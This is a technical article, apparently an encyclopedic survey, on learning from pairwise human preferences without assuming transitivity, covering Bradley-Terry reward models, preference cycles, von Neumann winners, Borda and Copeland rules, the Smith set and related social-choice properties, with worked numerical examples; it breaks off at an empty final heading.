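# Preference learning without assuming transitivity: general preference models, equilibrium policies and cyclic rankings

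## Pairwise preferences, reward models and preference cycles

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do from people's choices between alternatives. Its best-known use is training language models. A prompt, or request to the model, has an enormous number of possible responses. Nobody can write down a formula for how good each response is, but most people can read two and pick the better one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to two research groups who in 2011 independently proposed inferring a goal from qualitative feedback, such as choices between pairs of behaviours, instead of from numerical rewards.

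Most methods assume that one number per response can explain raters' choices between responses. This makes preferences transitive, so if raters favour A over B and B over C, they must also favour A over C. A group's preferences can be intransitive even when each member's preferences are transitive.

A policy assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, so a language model is a policy. A rater sees a prompt and two responses, y and y', and chooses one. P(y beats y') is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers y to y'. P(y beats y') and P(y' beats y) sum to 1, and a majority of raters favours y when P(y beats y') is above 1/2. The prompt stays fixed throughout, so the formulas omit it.

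### The Bradley-Terry model and the standard pipeline

Developers usually turn comparisons into numbers with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry reward model gives each response one score, r(y), and sets

P(y beats y') = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y')))

This is the logistic function of the difference r(y) − r(y'), so it depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 1/2, a gap of log 2 (about 0.69) gives 2/3, and twice that gap gives 4/5.

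*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives the usual derivation. A rater has a fixed utility for each response, and random noise from a Gumbel distribution shifts each utility at the moment of choice. The rater picks the response with the higher noisy utility. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows the logistic distribution, which yields the formula. The derivation works for one rater, or for many raters with identical utilities. If raters' utilities differ, the average of their choice probabilities generally does not fit the formula.

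Training then has two steps. In the first, developers fit the reward model, a neural network that outputs r(y). If a share p of raters chose y over y' and the model predicts q, the loss on that pair is −p log q − (1−p) log(1−q), which is smallest when q equals p. In the second step they train the policy π to maximize

(average of r(y) over responses y drawn from π) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and τ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The exact maximizer gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ). When τ is very small, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring response. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes the whole family of methods as fitting a scalar reward and then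 tilting the reference distribution by it.

Kaufmann and colleagues point out that training the reward model separately from the policy lets developers use ordinary supervised learning for the reward model, test it on its own, and train the policy on responses that no human has labelled. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the policy on the comparisons with no separate reward model. But it still has an implicit reward, and Dong and colleagues prove that the limits they find for reward models also apply to DPO.

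### How consistent raters produce a cycle

Take three raters and three responses:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 put A above B, raters 1 and 2 put B above C, and raters 2 and 3 put C above A. So P(A beats B), P(B beats C) and P(C beats A) are all 2/3. This is a preference cycle, and the Marquis de Condorcet described it in 1785. No reward can reproduce it, and the proof takes two lines:

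Suppose a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model r that gave the majority's choice the higher score in every pair would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). This is impossible, because r(A) cannot be greater than itself.

Preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model must pass a stricter numerical test. The model sets the log-odds of each comparison, log(P/(1−P)), equal to a difference in scores, so the log-odds around any loop must sum to zero. Dong and colleagues apply this test to the 2/3 cycle, where the log-odds sum to 3 log 2, about 2.08, instead of zero.

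The result of training on such data depends on which pairs the raters compared. If they compared all three pairs equally often, symmetry makes the best-fitting scores equal, so the model predicts 1/2 for every pair and the policy stays at its reference. If they compared only A with B and B with C, consecutive scores are log 2 apart, and the model predicts that A beats C with probability 4/5, although only 1/3 of raters prefer A to C. With a small τ, the policy then settles on A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same example to illustrate how sensitive reward models are to the choice of comparisons.

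A more detailed network does not solve the problem of cyclic preferences. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss into two parts, one from internal features too coarse to tell responses apart and one from sets of comparisons that no scalar score can fit. As the features get richer, their lower bound on the first part falls, but their lower bound on the second rises because the model can now distinguish responses that form cycles. On synthetic data and two public datasets of preferences about jokes and sushi, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

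A single individual can also make cyclic choices, for instance by judging each pair on a different criterion. Even these cycles may result from aggregation. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains a language model's cyclic choices as a mixture of several consistent orderings.

### Zero-sum games and Nash equilibrium

If no score can rank the responses, one can instead look for the policy that does best against its strongest competitor. This uses the mathematics of two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

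Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest useful case. A win has a payoff of 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A player who always makes the same move loses to an opponent who notices and plays the move that beats it. If the player instead chooses rock, paper and scissors at random with probabilities r, p and s, the average payoff is p − s against rock, s − r against paper and r − p against scissors. To keep all three from being negative, the player needs p ≥ s ≥ r ≥ p, so each probability must equal 1/3. The average payoff is then 0 whatever the opponent does.

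If both players use this mix, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A pair of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium.

Preferences turn into a game of this kind if each player picks a policy and the payoff is the margin, 2P(y beats y') − 1, averaged over the responses that the two policies produce. For the three raters above, the margins of the row response against the column response are:

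| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| **B** | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| **C** | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) derives the same matrix by averaging the three raters' individual margins. With A as rock, B as scissors and C as paper, every entry is one third of the rock-paper-scissors payoff. The equilibrium policy is therefore the same as in rock-paper-scissors and produces each response a third of the time. Against a policy that always produces A, it wins with probability (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3 = 1/2.

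For any set of preferences, an equilibrium policy π* wins at least half the time against every other policy. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that π* scores a margin of 0 against a copy of itself, and that at equilibrium no opponent can do better against π* than π* does. This argument doesn't use a reward. Such a policy is called a von Neumann winner, and it reduces to a single response when one response beats all the others.

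### When a reward model exists

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair of responses is exactly tied, a reward can capture a set of preferences if and only if the responses contain no preference cycle. Here, a reward r "captures" the preferences if r(y) > r(y') whenever P(y beats y') > 1/2, regardless of the size of the majority.

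The argument above covers one direction. For the other, suppose there is no cycle. Then some response beats all the rest. If none did, we could keep moving from each response to one that beats it. Because the set is finite, we would eventually return to an earlier response, which would make a cycle. We give the unbeaten response the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the others.

To check whether preferences contain a cycle, it is enough to look for cycles of three. In any longer cycle, if the third member beats the first, the first three form a cycle. If the first beats the third, dropping the second leaves a shorter cycle, and the same step applies again.

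Preferences can meet this loose standard even when the usual pipeline fails. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 2/3. A reward can capture this order because there is no cycle, but Bradley-Terry scores that fit the first two comparisons predict that A beats C with probability 4/5. The error can also change which option ranks first. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two raters rank A > B > C and three rank C > A > B. C beats both alternatives by three votes to two, but A has the better average rank, and a Bradley-Terry reward puts A on top.

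### How likely cycles become as responses multiply

Cycles are unusual with three responses but become more likely with more. When Liu and colleagues drew random population shares for the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% of the draws gave a cycle. Their first probability theorem assumes that m ≥ 3 raters each independently draw a ranking of n responses, with all rankings equally likely (the "impartial culture" assumption in social choice theory). The probability of at least one cycle is then at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on m or n.

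A short calculation for three raters makes the rate plausible. Three rankings of three responses can combine in 216 ways, and 12 of these (1 in 18) give a cycle. If n responses are divided into separate groups of three, the orders within different groups are independent, so the chance that no group has a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). That is 56% for 30 responses and 0.3% for 300, not counting cycles that run across groups.

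Their second theorem drops the equal likelihood. Each response has a positive weight, and a rater builds a ranking from the top down, choosing the next response with probability proportional to its weight among those left. This is the Luce model. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the exponential result survives, but the constants now depend on the bounds and on the number of raters. (Dong and colleagues describe the result as one about a growing pool of annotators. In the theorem the panel is fixed and the number of responses grows.)

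Under the Luce model, the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with each response's score equal to the logarithm of its weight. The population's preferences therefore have no cycles, and a reward model fits them perfectly. The cycles in the theorem occur in the majority votes of a small panel and come from sampling noise. The theorem is a good reason not to treat a few raters' majority votes as the truth about thousands of responses, but it is much weaker evidence that a whole population's preferences are cyclic.

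Older work on voting supports this reading. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, proved that with three options and very large samples, cycles are most likely under the impartial culture, at 8.8%, unless the population is itself cyclic. If the population has a transitive majority order without ties, the probability goes to zero as the sample grows. They conjecture the same for more options. Small samples can behave differently, since for any fixed sample size they construct a non-cyclic population whose samples produce cycles almost half the time. List (2001), in *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, found that slight systematic departures from equally likely rankings typically send the probability of a cycle to zero, but send it to one if the departure follows Condorcet's pattern.

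### Whether real raters fit the assumptions

Both theorems of Liu and colleagues also require a kind of independence that real raters probably lack. The Luce model is equivalent to each rater drawing a separate random score for every response, so a rater who likes one short, blunt answer is no more likely than anyone else to like another. Real tastes carry over from one response to the next, which can make cycles more or less frequent. If the responses lie along a line and every rater likes them less the further they are from a personal favourite, an odd number of raters can never produce a cycle. If the population instead divides into three camps like the three raters above, the cycle persists however many raters are added.

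Elections are the best-studied case. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, with about 1,730 respondents each, and turned people's ratings of parties or candidates into rankings. Only Peru's 2011 presidential election had a cycle that left no winner, and that cycle disappeared once they applied the survey's weights. Five of the 8,099 triples of options (0.06%) were cyclic. They attribute the rarity of cycles to structure in voters' preferences, since ideological distance strongly predicts how people rate parties. Unlike elections, though, preference datasets for language models often have few raters and many options.

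Data on small panels come closer. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, had professional designers rank images from four AI generators, and they resampled three older datasets to the same shape of four items and five raters:

| Source of rankings | Panels with a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| Random rankings | 21.1% |
| Films | 14.6% |
| Sushi | 10.7% |
| AI-generated images, general raters | 6.0% |
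| Graphic designs, nine criteria | 6.2% to 15.0% |

Real raters produce fewer cycles than random ones in every row, though the difference is not statistically significant for five of the nine design criteria. Zhu and colleagues conclude that designers share a weak common ordering and do not form factions. However, a low cycle rate does not rule out factions. If designers split into two opposed camps, the larger camp's ranking would decide every pair, and there would also be few cycles. Still, rates of 6% to 15% are far above the rate in elections, and they come from only four items, whereas a language model can produce thousands of responses to one prompt. Some of these cycles must be noise from five-person panels, and the cycle rate alone cannot separate that noise from lasting disagreement.

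## Four definitions of the best response when preferences form a cycle

When preferences contain a cycle, every response may lose to some other response, so "the best response" needs a definition. Researchers mostly use four: the Condorcet, Copeland, Borda and von Neumann winners. A single example is enough to separate them. Suppose raters compare three responses, a, b and c, with

P(a beats b) = 0.6, P(b beats c) = 0.7, P(c beats a) = 0.9

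The majorities in this cycle differ in size. Raters slightly favour a over b and overwhelmingly favour c over a. In the previous section's three-rater cycle, all the majorities were the same size, so no response could be better than another under any definition.

Raters with consistent rankings could not produce these exact numbers. A strict ranking of three responses agrees with at most two of the three links in the cycle, so if every rater had one, the three probabilities would sum to at most 2. They sum to 2.2, so at least a fifth of the raters must make cyclic choices. The calculations below don't depend on where the probabilities come from.

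### The definitions

A Condorcet winner beats every other option more than half the time. There is never more than one, because two options cannot each beat the other. The example has none, since a loses to c, b loses to a, and c loses to b.

Much of the theory assumes that a Condorcet winner exists. In the dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) tabulates twelve algorithms. Six assume a Condorcet winner, and most of the others assume a transitive order, which implies one. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) tests the assumption on 136 ranking functions for web search, using simulated users who wanted general information on a broad topic. The share of random subsets of these functions that had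 a Condorcet winner fell quickly as the subsets grew.

A Copeland winner beats the largest number of other options. At least one always exists, but there may be several. In the example each response beats one other, so all three tie. Only the number of wins matters, so a win with probability 0.51 counts as much as a win with probability 0.99.

The Borda winner has the highest Borda score, which is an option's average probability of beating the other options:

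- a: (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35
- b: (0.4 + 0.7)/2 = 0.55
- c: (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.60

So c is the Borda winner, mostly because of its large win over a, even though 70% of raters prefer b to c. A Borda winner always exists, and it is unique unless the top scores tie. Even when a Condorcet winner exists, the Borda winner can be a different response. In the five-rater example of the previous section, C beat both alternatives but A had a better average rank.

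The von Neumann winner is the equilibrium mix from the previous section, which wins at least half the time against every option. Voting theorists had studied it as the maximal lottery since the 1960s, before Dudík and colleagues gave it its current name.

| Definition | Always exists? | Unique? | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | No | Yes, if it exists | None |
| Copeland winner | Yes | Often not | a, b and c tie |
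| Borda winner | Yes | Unless top scores are equal | c |
| Von Neumann winner | Yes | Except for special sets of margins | a 2/7, b 4/7, c 1/7 |

### Deriving the mix

The margins in the example are 0.2 for a over b, 0.4 for b over c and 0.8 for c over a. If the mix has weights p_a, p_b and p_c, it avoids losing to any response when

- against a: 0.8 p_c − 0.2 p_b ≥ 0
- against b: 0.2 p_a − 0.4 p_c ≥ 0
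- against c: 0.4 p_b − 0.8 p_a ≥ 0

None of the weights can be zero. If p_c were zero, the condition against a would force p_b to be zero, and the condition against c would then force p_a to be zero too. The same argument applies to p_a and p_b.

The average of the three left-hand sides, weighted by p_a, p_b and p_c, is the mix's margin against a copy of itself, which must be 0. Since the left-hand sides are non-negative and the weights are positive, each left-hand side must be 0. That gives p_b = 4p_c and p_a = 2p_c. The weights sum to 1, so p_a = 2/7, p_b = 4/7 and p_c = 1/7.

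The same steps work for any cycle of three. If the margins are α for a over b, β for b over c and γ for c over a, the weights are in the ratio β : γ : α. Each option's weight is therefore proportional to the margin between the other two. Putting the probabilities back in confirms the result:

- against a: (2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.9)/7 = 3.5/7 = 1/2
- against b: (2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3)/7 = 3.5/7 = 1/2
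- against c: (2 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.5)/7 = 3.5/7 = 1/2

The Borda winner, c, gets the smallest weight because it beats a so heavily that a little of c is enough to offset a's advantage over b. The mix also needs a lot of b, since b is the only response that beats c.

The Borda winner, c, does best against an opponent that picks each option equally often. It wins 57% of the time against that opponent, counting c against c as a half, while the mix wins 50%. But c wins only 30% of the time against b. The single response with the highest guaranteed win rate is b, which wins at least 40% of the time against any option, and mixing raises that guarantee to 50%.

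The mix that provides this guarantee still produces a two times in seven, although 90% of raters prefer c to a. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* makes the related objection that randomness can be undesirable where consistency and reliability are critical.

With more options, the von Neumann winner usually gives most of them no weight, and it can leave out the Copeland and Borda winners. In a five-option example constructed by Dudík and colleagues, options 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.75. Option 4 beats options 2 and 3 with probability 0.6 and option 5 with probability 0.75, but it beats option 1 with probability only 0.25. Option 4 is both the Copeland winner and the Borda winner. The von Neumann winner puts a third of its weight on each of options 1, 2 and 3, and beats option 4 with probability about 0.52.

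Such cases seem to be rare. In more than a million preference matrices that Dudík and colleagues drew from the web search data, the von Neumann winner included at least one Copeland winner over 99.9% of the time. It never mixed more than five options, and it nearly always used one or three. The number is usually odd because the options with positive weight must satisfy equalities like the three above, and with an even number of options these equalities have no non-zero solution unless the margins happen to satisfy an extra equation.

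### Why a von Neumann winner always exists

The proof uses the preference game from the previous section, whose payoff is the average margin. Let M be the table of margins, w the first player's mix, and u the second player's mix.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem (1928) shows that the order of moves doesn't matter in a finite zero-sum game where both players may randomize. The first player can guarantee the same payoff v whether they announce their mix w before the second player chooses u or choose it after seeing u.

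The preference game is also antisymmetric, meaning that M(y, y') = −M(y', y), so both players are in the same position. If the first player can guarantee v, so can the second. Their payoffs sum to zero, so v cannot be positive. It cannot be negative either, because each player could then hold the other below zero, and two payoffs that sum to zero cannot both be negative. So v = 0, and some mix has an average margin of at least 0 against every opponent, which is the definition of a von Neumann winner.

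If a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only von Neumann winner. Any mix that gives weight to other options loses to the Condorcet winner, because those options lose to it and it only ties with itself.

A linear program finds the mix by choosing the weights and a number v. It maximizes v while requiring that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and that the mix's average margin against every option y' is at least v. Checking single options is enough, because the margin against a mix is an average of the margins against its members. For the example, the program contains the three inequalities above with v in place of 0, and its solution is v = 0 with weights 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7.

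*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that the running time is polynomial in the size of the margin table, which is practical for a few hundred AI models or candidate responses. But a thousand responses make 499,500 pairs, and a language model can write far too many responses to list. Training methods therefore approach the equilibrium without building the table.

The von Neumann winner is unique except in special cases. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the set of margin tables with more than one winner as negligible, and notes that there is always exactly one when the number of voters is odd and all of them have strict preferences.

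Exact ties are the usual exception, and the von Neumann winner can change sharply near them. Suppose P(a beats b) in the example is 0.5 instead. Then b alone is a von Neumann winner, and so is any mix of a and b in which a has a weight of at most 1/3. At 0.51, the unique winner is roughly 33% a, 66% b and 2% c. At 0.49, b beats both other responses and gets all the weight, so a two-point change in this one comparison moves about a third of the probability.

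### What a reward model learns from cyclic preferences

A Bradley-Terry reward model still produces scores when the preferences are cyclic. Suppose developers draw pairs of responses independently from a distribution D, and the model can give each response any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the result. The loss, averaged over pairs, is −P(y beats z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ is the logistic function. Its derivative with respect to r(y) is

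D(y) × (average over z drawn from D of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y beats z))

At the minimum this is zero for every response that D can produce. The model therefore predicts each response's average win rate against D correctly, even if its predictions for individual pairs are wrong. The predicted average rises with r(y), so the scores rank the responses by their true average win rates. If D is uniform, this is the Borda order. Halpern and colleagues trace the matching condition back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

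When raters compare all three pairs of the example equally often, the best-fitting scores are about −0.41 for a, 0.14 for b and 0.28 for c. The resulting predictions are:

| | True probability | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a beats b | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| b beats c | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| c beats a | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Each prediction is about 0.23 too low. The errors for each response have to cancel, so the error must be the same for every pair around the cycle. As a result, the model predicts the wrong majority preference in two of the three pairs. If the KL penalty is small, the trained policy almost always produces c. If the reference policy is uniform, the trained policy favours c most and a least however large the penalty is, whereas the von Neumann winner favours b most and c least.

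Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove more generally that for some preferences and reference policies, neither reward-based training nor DPO reaches the von Neumann winner.

The theorem describes an ideal case. A real reward model scores all responses with one set of parameters, so changing one score also changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a result in which a fitted reward that is linear in a fixed set of features can rank two responses in the wrong order even though every rater agrees on which is better.

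Developers also often replace the raters' split with a single majority label before fitting. The average win rate then becomes the share of other responses that a response beats, so the scores follow the Copeland order. In the example, all three scores are then equal, so the policy stays at its reference.

### How the reward depends on the comparisons

The average win rate depends on D, so a different mix of responses in the data can reverse the order. In this table a response's win rate against itself is 1/2:

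| Responses in the data | Win rate of a | Win rate of b | Win rate of c | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.57 | c |
| 80% a, 10% b, 10% c | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.80 | c |
| 10% a, 80% b, 10% c | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.38 | a |
| 10% a, 10% b, 80% c | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.52 | b |

The raters are the same in every row. When one response makes up most of the data, whichever response beats it gets the highest reward. If the data come from the von Neumann winner, every response has a win rate of exactly 1/2, so all the scores are equal and the reward can't guide training.

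Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that whenever the Bradley-Terry model cannot fit the preferences exactly, the fitted scores depend on how often each response appears in the data. Suppose the fitted model gets the probability that y beats y' wrong. Its average prediction for y is still correct on the original data, because its other errors cancel this one. If y' becomes more common, the error on y' counts for more and the errors no longer cancel, so the old scores cannot be the best fit.

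A model that takes both responses as input avoids the problem in principle, because its best prediction for each pair is the true preference probability, however often the pair appears in the data. Munos and colleagues point out that when developers collect new comparisons from an updated policy, they can keep and extend the old preference model, whereas they would have to refit a reward model. They concede that with limited data or an imperfect network, a preference model can also depend on the mix of pairs in the data, because it is more accurate where there are more comparisons.

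Reward-maximizing policies are also sensitive to small changes in the mix of raters. Munos and colleagues give an example with three groups of raters, each with a strict preference between only one pair of responses, whose combined preferences form a cycle. When the groups are equal in size, the von Neumann winner gives each response a weight of one third. If one group shrinks slightly, a reward-maximizing policy always chooses y₁, and if that group grows slightly, the policy always chooses y₂. The von Neumann winner's weights change only slightly near this even split, but they can jump in other cases, as the tie between a and b showed.

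### Two meanings of "Copeland winner"

Swamy and colleagues describe the Copeland winner as the option that beats the largest number of others, but their formula selects the option with the largest sum of margins. The two definitions agree in their example table, where every entry is 1, 0 or −1, because each option's sum is its number of wins minus its number of losses.

With graded preferences, the formula and the Copeland rule can give different results. In the example, the margins sum to −0.6 for a, 0.2 for b and 0.4 for c, so the formula selects c, while the Copeland rule leaves all three tied. Summing margins ranks the options as the Borda rule does, but on a different scale. With n options, the sum equals (n − 1) × (2 × Borda score − 1), which for c is 2 × (2 × 0.6 − 1) = 0.4.

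When preferences are graded, training with a reward model is akin to computing Borda winners, not Copeland winners as Swamy and colleagues write. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) similarly calls a Borda count over a round robin "Copeland's method", which is correct only if raters judge each pair once.

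## Social-choice properties of the von Neumann winner

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Germain Kreweras described the von Neumann winner in this setting in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied it in 1984 as the maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. They observe that preference training, which turns a group's preferences into a probability distribution over responses, is what voting theorists call a probabilistic social choice function. Developers can therefore choose a training objective as they would a voting rule, by its properties.

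### The case against Bradley-Terry training

In the five-rater example from the first section, where the responses are colours, two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Blue is the first choice of a majority, but a reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair ranks red first.

Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two and gets the higher reward. Nobody ranks green first, and nobody's ranking of red and blue depends on whether green is present, yet including green changes which of the two the policy produces. Maura-Rivero and colleagues add a third criticism, which concerns cycles. When three colours form an evenly balanced cycle, their correct scores are equal, but training noise leaves one score slightly higher, and a policy trained without a KL penalty then always produces that colour.

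They tested all three cases by asking Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, for its favourite colour. Each dataset had 2,048 comparisons sampled from an invented population. They trained one copy of the model against a fitted reward model and another with the self-play algorithm of Swamy and colleagues, which approaches the von Neumann winner.

| Population | Reward-model training | Self-play training |
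|---|---|---|
| Five people, three colours | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same people, without green | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Three people in an even cycle | Green, always | Each colour about a third of the time |

These results confirm that each method reaches its theoretical target when there are three possible answers, but they are little evidence of how the methods behave on free text. The self-play policy had an advantage because it used the voters' percentages directly from the dataset, whereas the other policy relied on a neural network fitted to the same data. The experimenters also helped self-play by filling 10% of each batch with colours drawn uniformly.

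### Majorities and irrelevant alternatives

The von Neumann winner gives a Condorcet winner all the probability whenever one exists, as the previous section showed, so it is Condorcet consistent. It is also majority consistent, because a response that more than half of raters rank first beats every other response and is therefore a Condorcet winner. In the colour example, the von Neumann winner always produces blue.

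The von Neumann winner doesn't always satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues define as the requirement that the choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two. The property holds in the colour example because blue beats both red and green, so it is still the Condorcet winner after green is added. But in the previous section's example, if a and b are the only responses, a gets all the probability because 60% of raters prefer it. Adding c changes the mix to 2/7 a, 4/7 b and 1/7 c, so b becomes twice as likely as a, although no rater's preference between a and b has changed.

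A weaker version does hold. We say the group prefers one mix to another if the first has a positive average margin against the second. This comparison depends only on the margins between options in the two mixes, so adding c can change which mix is unbeaten but not the group's preference for a over b.

The weaker version matters because Kenneth Arrow proved in his 1950 impossibility theorem that, with three or more options, no deterministic ranking rule can satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, respect unanimous preferences and avoid making one person a dictator. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that exactly one rule for ranking lotteries satisfies the corresponding conditions and treats all voters equally. Its top-ranked lottery is the von Neumann winner. The proof needs assumptions about how individuals compare lotteries, for example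 that a person who prefers p to q also prefers any blend of the two to q.

### The Smith set

Most prompts have too many possible responses for one to beat all the rest. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside it, and it always exists. If we add a fourth response d that loses to a, b and c to the running example, the Smith set is {a, b, c}. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give the example of summaries of the French Revolution, where there may be no summary that beats all the others, but a group of good ones may beat every summary outside it.

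Liu and colleagues prove that, without exact ties, the von Neumann winner only produces members of the Smith set. The proof below follows the argument in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a von Neumann winner w gives some probability to responses outside the Smith set.

- If all its probability is outside, any member of the Smith set beats it.
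- Otherwise, let u be the policy that draws from w but keeps only responses in the Smith set. When w produces a Smith-set response, its average margin against u is 0, because it is then playing against a copy of itself. When w produces any other response, its margin is negative, because that response loses to everything u can produce. So w loses to u overall.

Both cases contradict the fact that w loses to nothing.

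The von Neumann winner need not include every response in the Smith set. In an example from Liu and colleagues, four responses form a cycle in which every pairwise majority is 2/3. The winner gives three of them probability 1/3 each and the fourth probability 0. The fourth beats one of the three but loses to the other two.

Smith consistency can also fail to rule out any response when there are very many of them. If a coin flip decided every majority, the probability that a single cycle contains all the responses would approach 1 as their number grew. Such a cycle would put every response in the Smith set. Liu and colleagues take this result as a sign that the equilibrium could preserve a preference for any response.

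### Clones and merged populations

A clone is a near-copy of a response, so similar that raters treat the two alike in comparisons with anything else. Clones are common in language, where a sentence has many paraphrases. Suppose b in the running example has a clone, and raters are evenly split between the two copies. The Borda scores change:

| | a | b (each copy) | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the clone | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
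| With the clone | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Duplicating b changes the Borda winner from c to b, because c is now compared with both copies of b. The response with the highest reward changes in the same way if raters compare all pairs equally often. The von Neumann winner still assigns probability 2/7 to a and 1/7 to c, and the two copies of b share 4/7. If raters slightly prefer one copy, that copy gets the whole 4/7.

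Clones can also distort the policy that a KL penalty produces. Maura-Rivero and colleagues borrow an example from a 2023 paper by Xu and colleagues about the words "cat", "feline" and "dog". If "cat" and "dog" have equal rewards and the reference policy is uniform, each gets probability 1/2. Adding "feline", a synonym for "cat" with the same reward, cuts the probability of "dog" to 1/3. This behaviour satisfies a different condition also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the ratio between two options' probabilities to stay fixed when a third is added.

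If two groups of raters have the same von Neumann winner, it is also a von Neumann winner for the combined group. Each combined margin is the average of the two groups' margins, weighted by group size, so a mix that doesn't lose to any alternative in either group doesn't lose to any in the combined group.

The Copeland rule lacks this property. Suppose one group has the preferences of the running example. In a second group of equal size, b beats a with probability 0.9, c beats b with probability 0.6, and a beats c with probability 0.6. In each group, every response wins one comparison, so all three are Copeland winners. In the combined group, b beats a with probability 0.65 and beats c with probability 0.55, so b is the only Copeland winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues credit a 2016 paper by Brandl, Brandt and Seedig with proving that the von Neumann winner has both the clone property and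 the merged-population property.

### Other payoffs for the preference game

Shi and colleagues replace the margin payoff in the preference game with a function g(P), where P is the probability that the first player's response beats the second's, and ask which functions preserve the properties above. Adding a constant to g does not change the equilibria, so we can set g(1/2) = 0. Shi and colleagues again assume that there are no exact ties.

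| Property of the first player's equilibrium policy | Condition on g |
|---|---|
| Always produces a Condorcet winner if one exists | g(P) < 0 below 1/2 and g(P) ≥ 0 above it |
| Also mixes responses whenever there is no Condorcet winner | in addition, g(P) + g(1 − P) ≥ 0 |
| Stays within the Smith set | in addition, g(P) + g(1 − P) = 0 |

The last two rows assume that g is continuous at 1/2. The condition for the Smith set means that reversing a comparison flips the sign of the payoff, so a policy's average payoff against a copy of itself is 0. The proof for the Smith set depends on this fact.

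The condition can fail if, for example, the payoff is the margin but losses count double. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.9, and a fourth response, d, beats each of them with probability 0.49. Against an even mix of the three, each member of the cycle has an expected payoff of (0 + 0.8 − 1.6)/3, about −0.27, while d has −0.04. The equilibrium policy therefore always produces d, even though d loses to every other response.

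Many payoffs do satisfy the condition, including the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)). If the population fits the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds payoff is the difference between two rewards, so the game reduces to ordinary reward maximization. Payoffs that satisfy the condition can still give different mixes, as the running example shows:

| Payoff | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 28.6% | 57.1% | 14.3% |
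| Log-odds | 24.6% | 63.7% | 11.8% |
| +1 for a majority win, −1 for a loss | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Merging populations gives a reason to prefer the margin as the payoff. A combined group's margins are averages of the separate groups' margins. Log-odds and majority wins do not average this way, so the argument for consistency fails for those payoffs.

Shi and colleagues also treat an imperfect preference model as a transformation of the true probabilities. The equilibrium stays inside the Smith set if the model gets every majority right and its predictions for the two orders of a pair sum to 1, even if its probabilities are otherwise wrong. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use do not guarantee that these predictions sum to 1.

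### When the equilibrium is a mix

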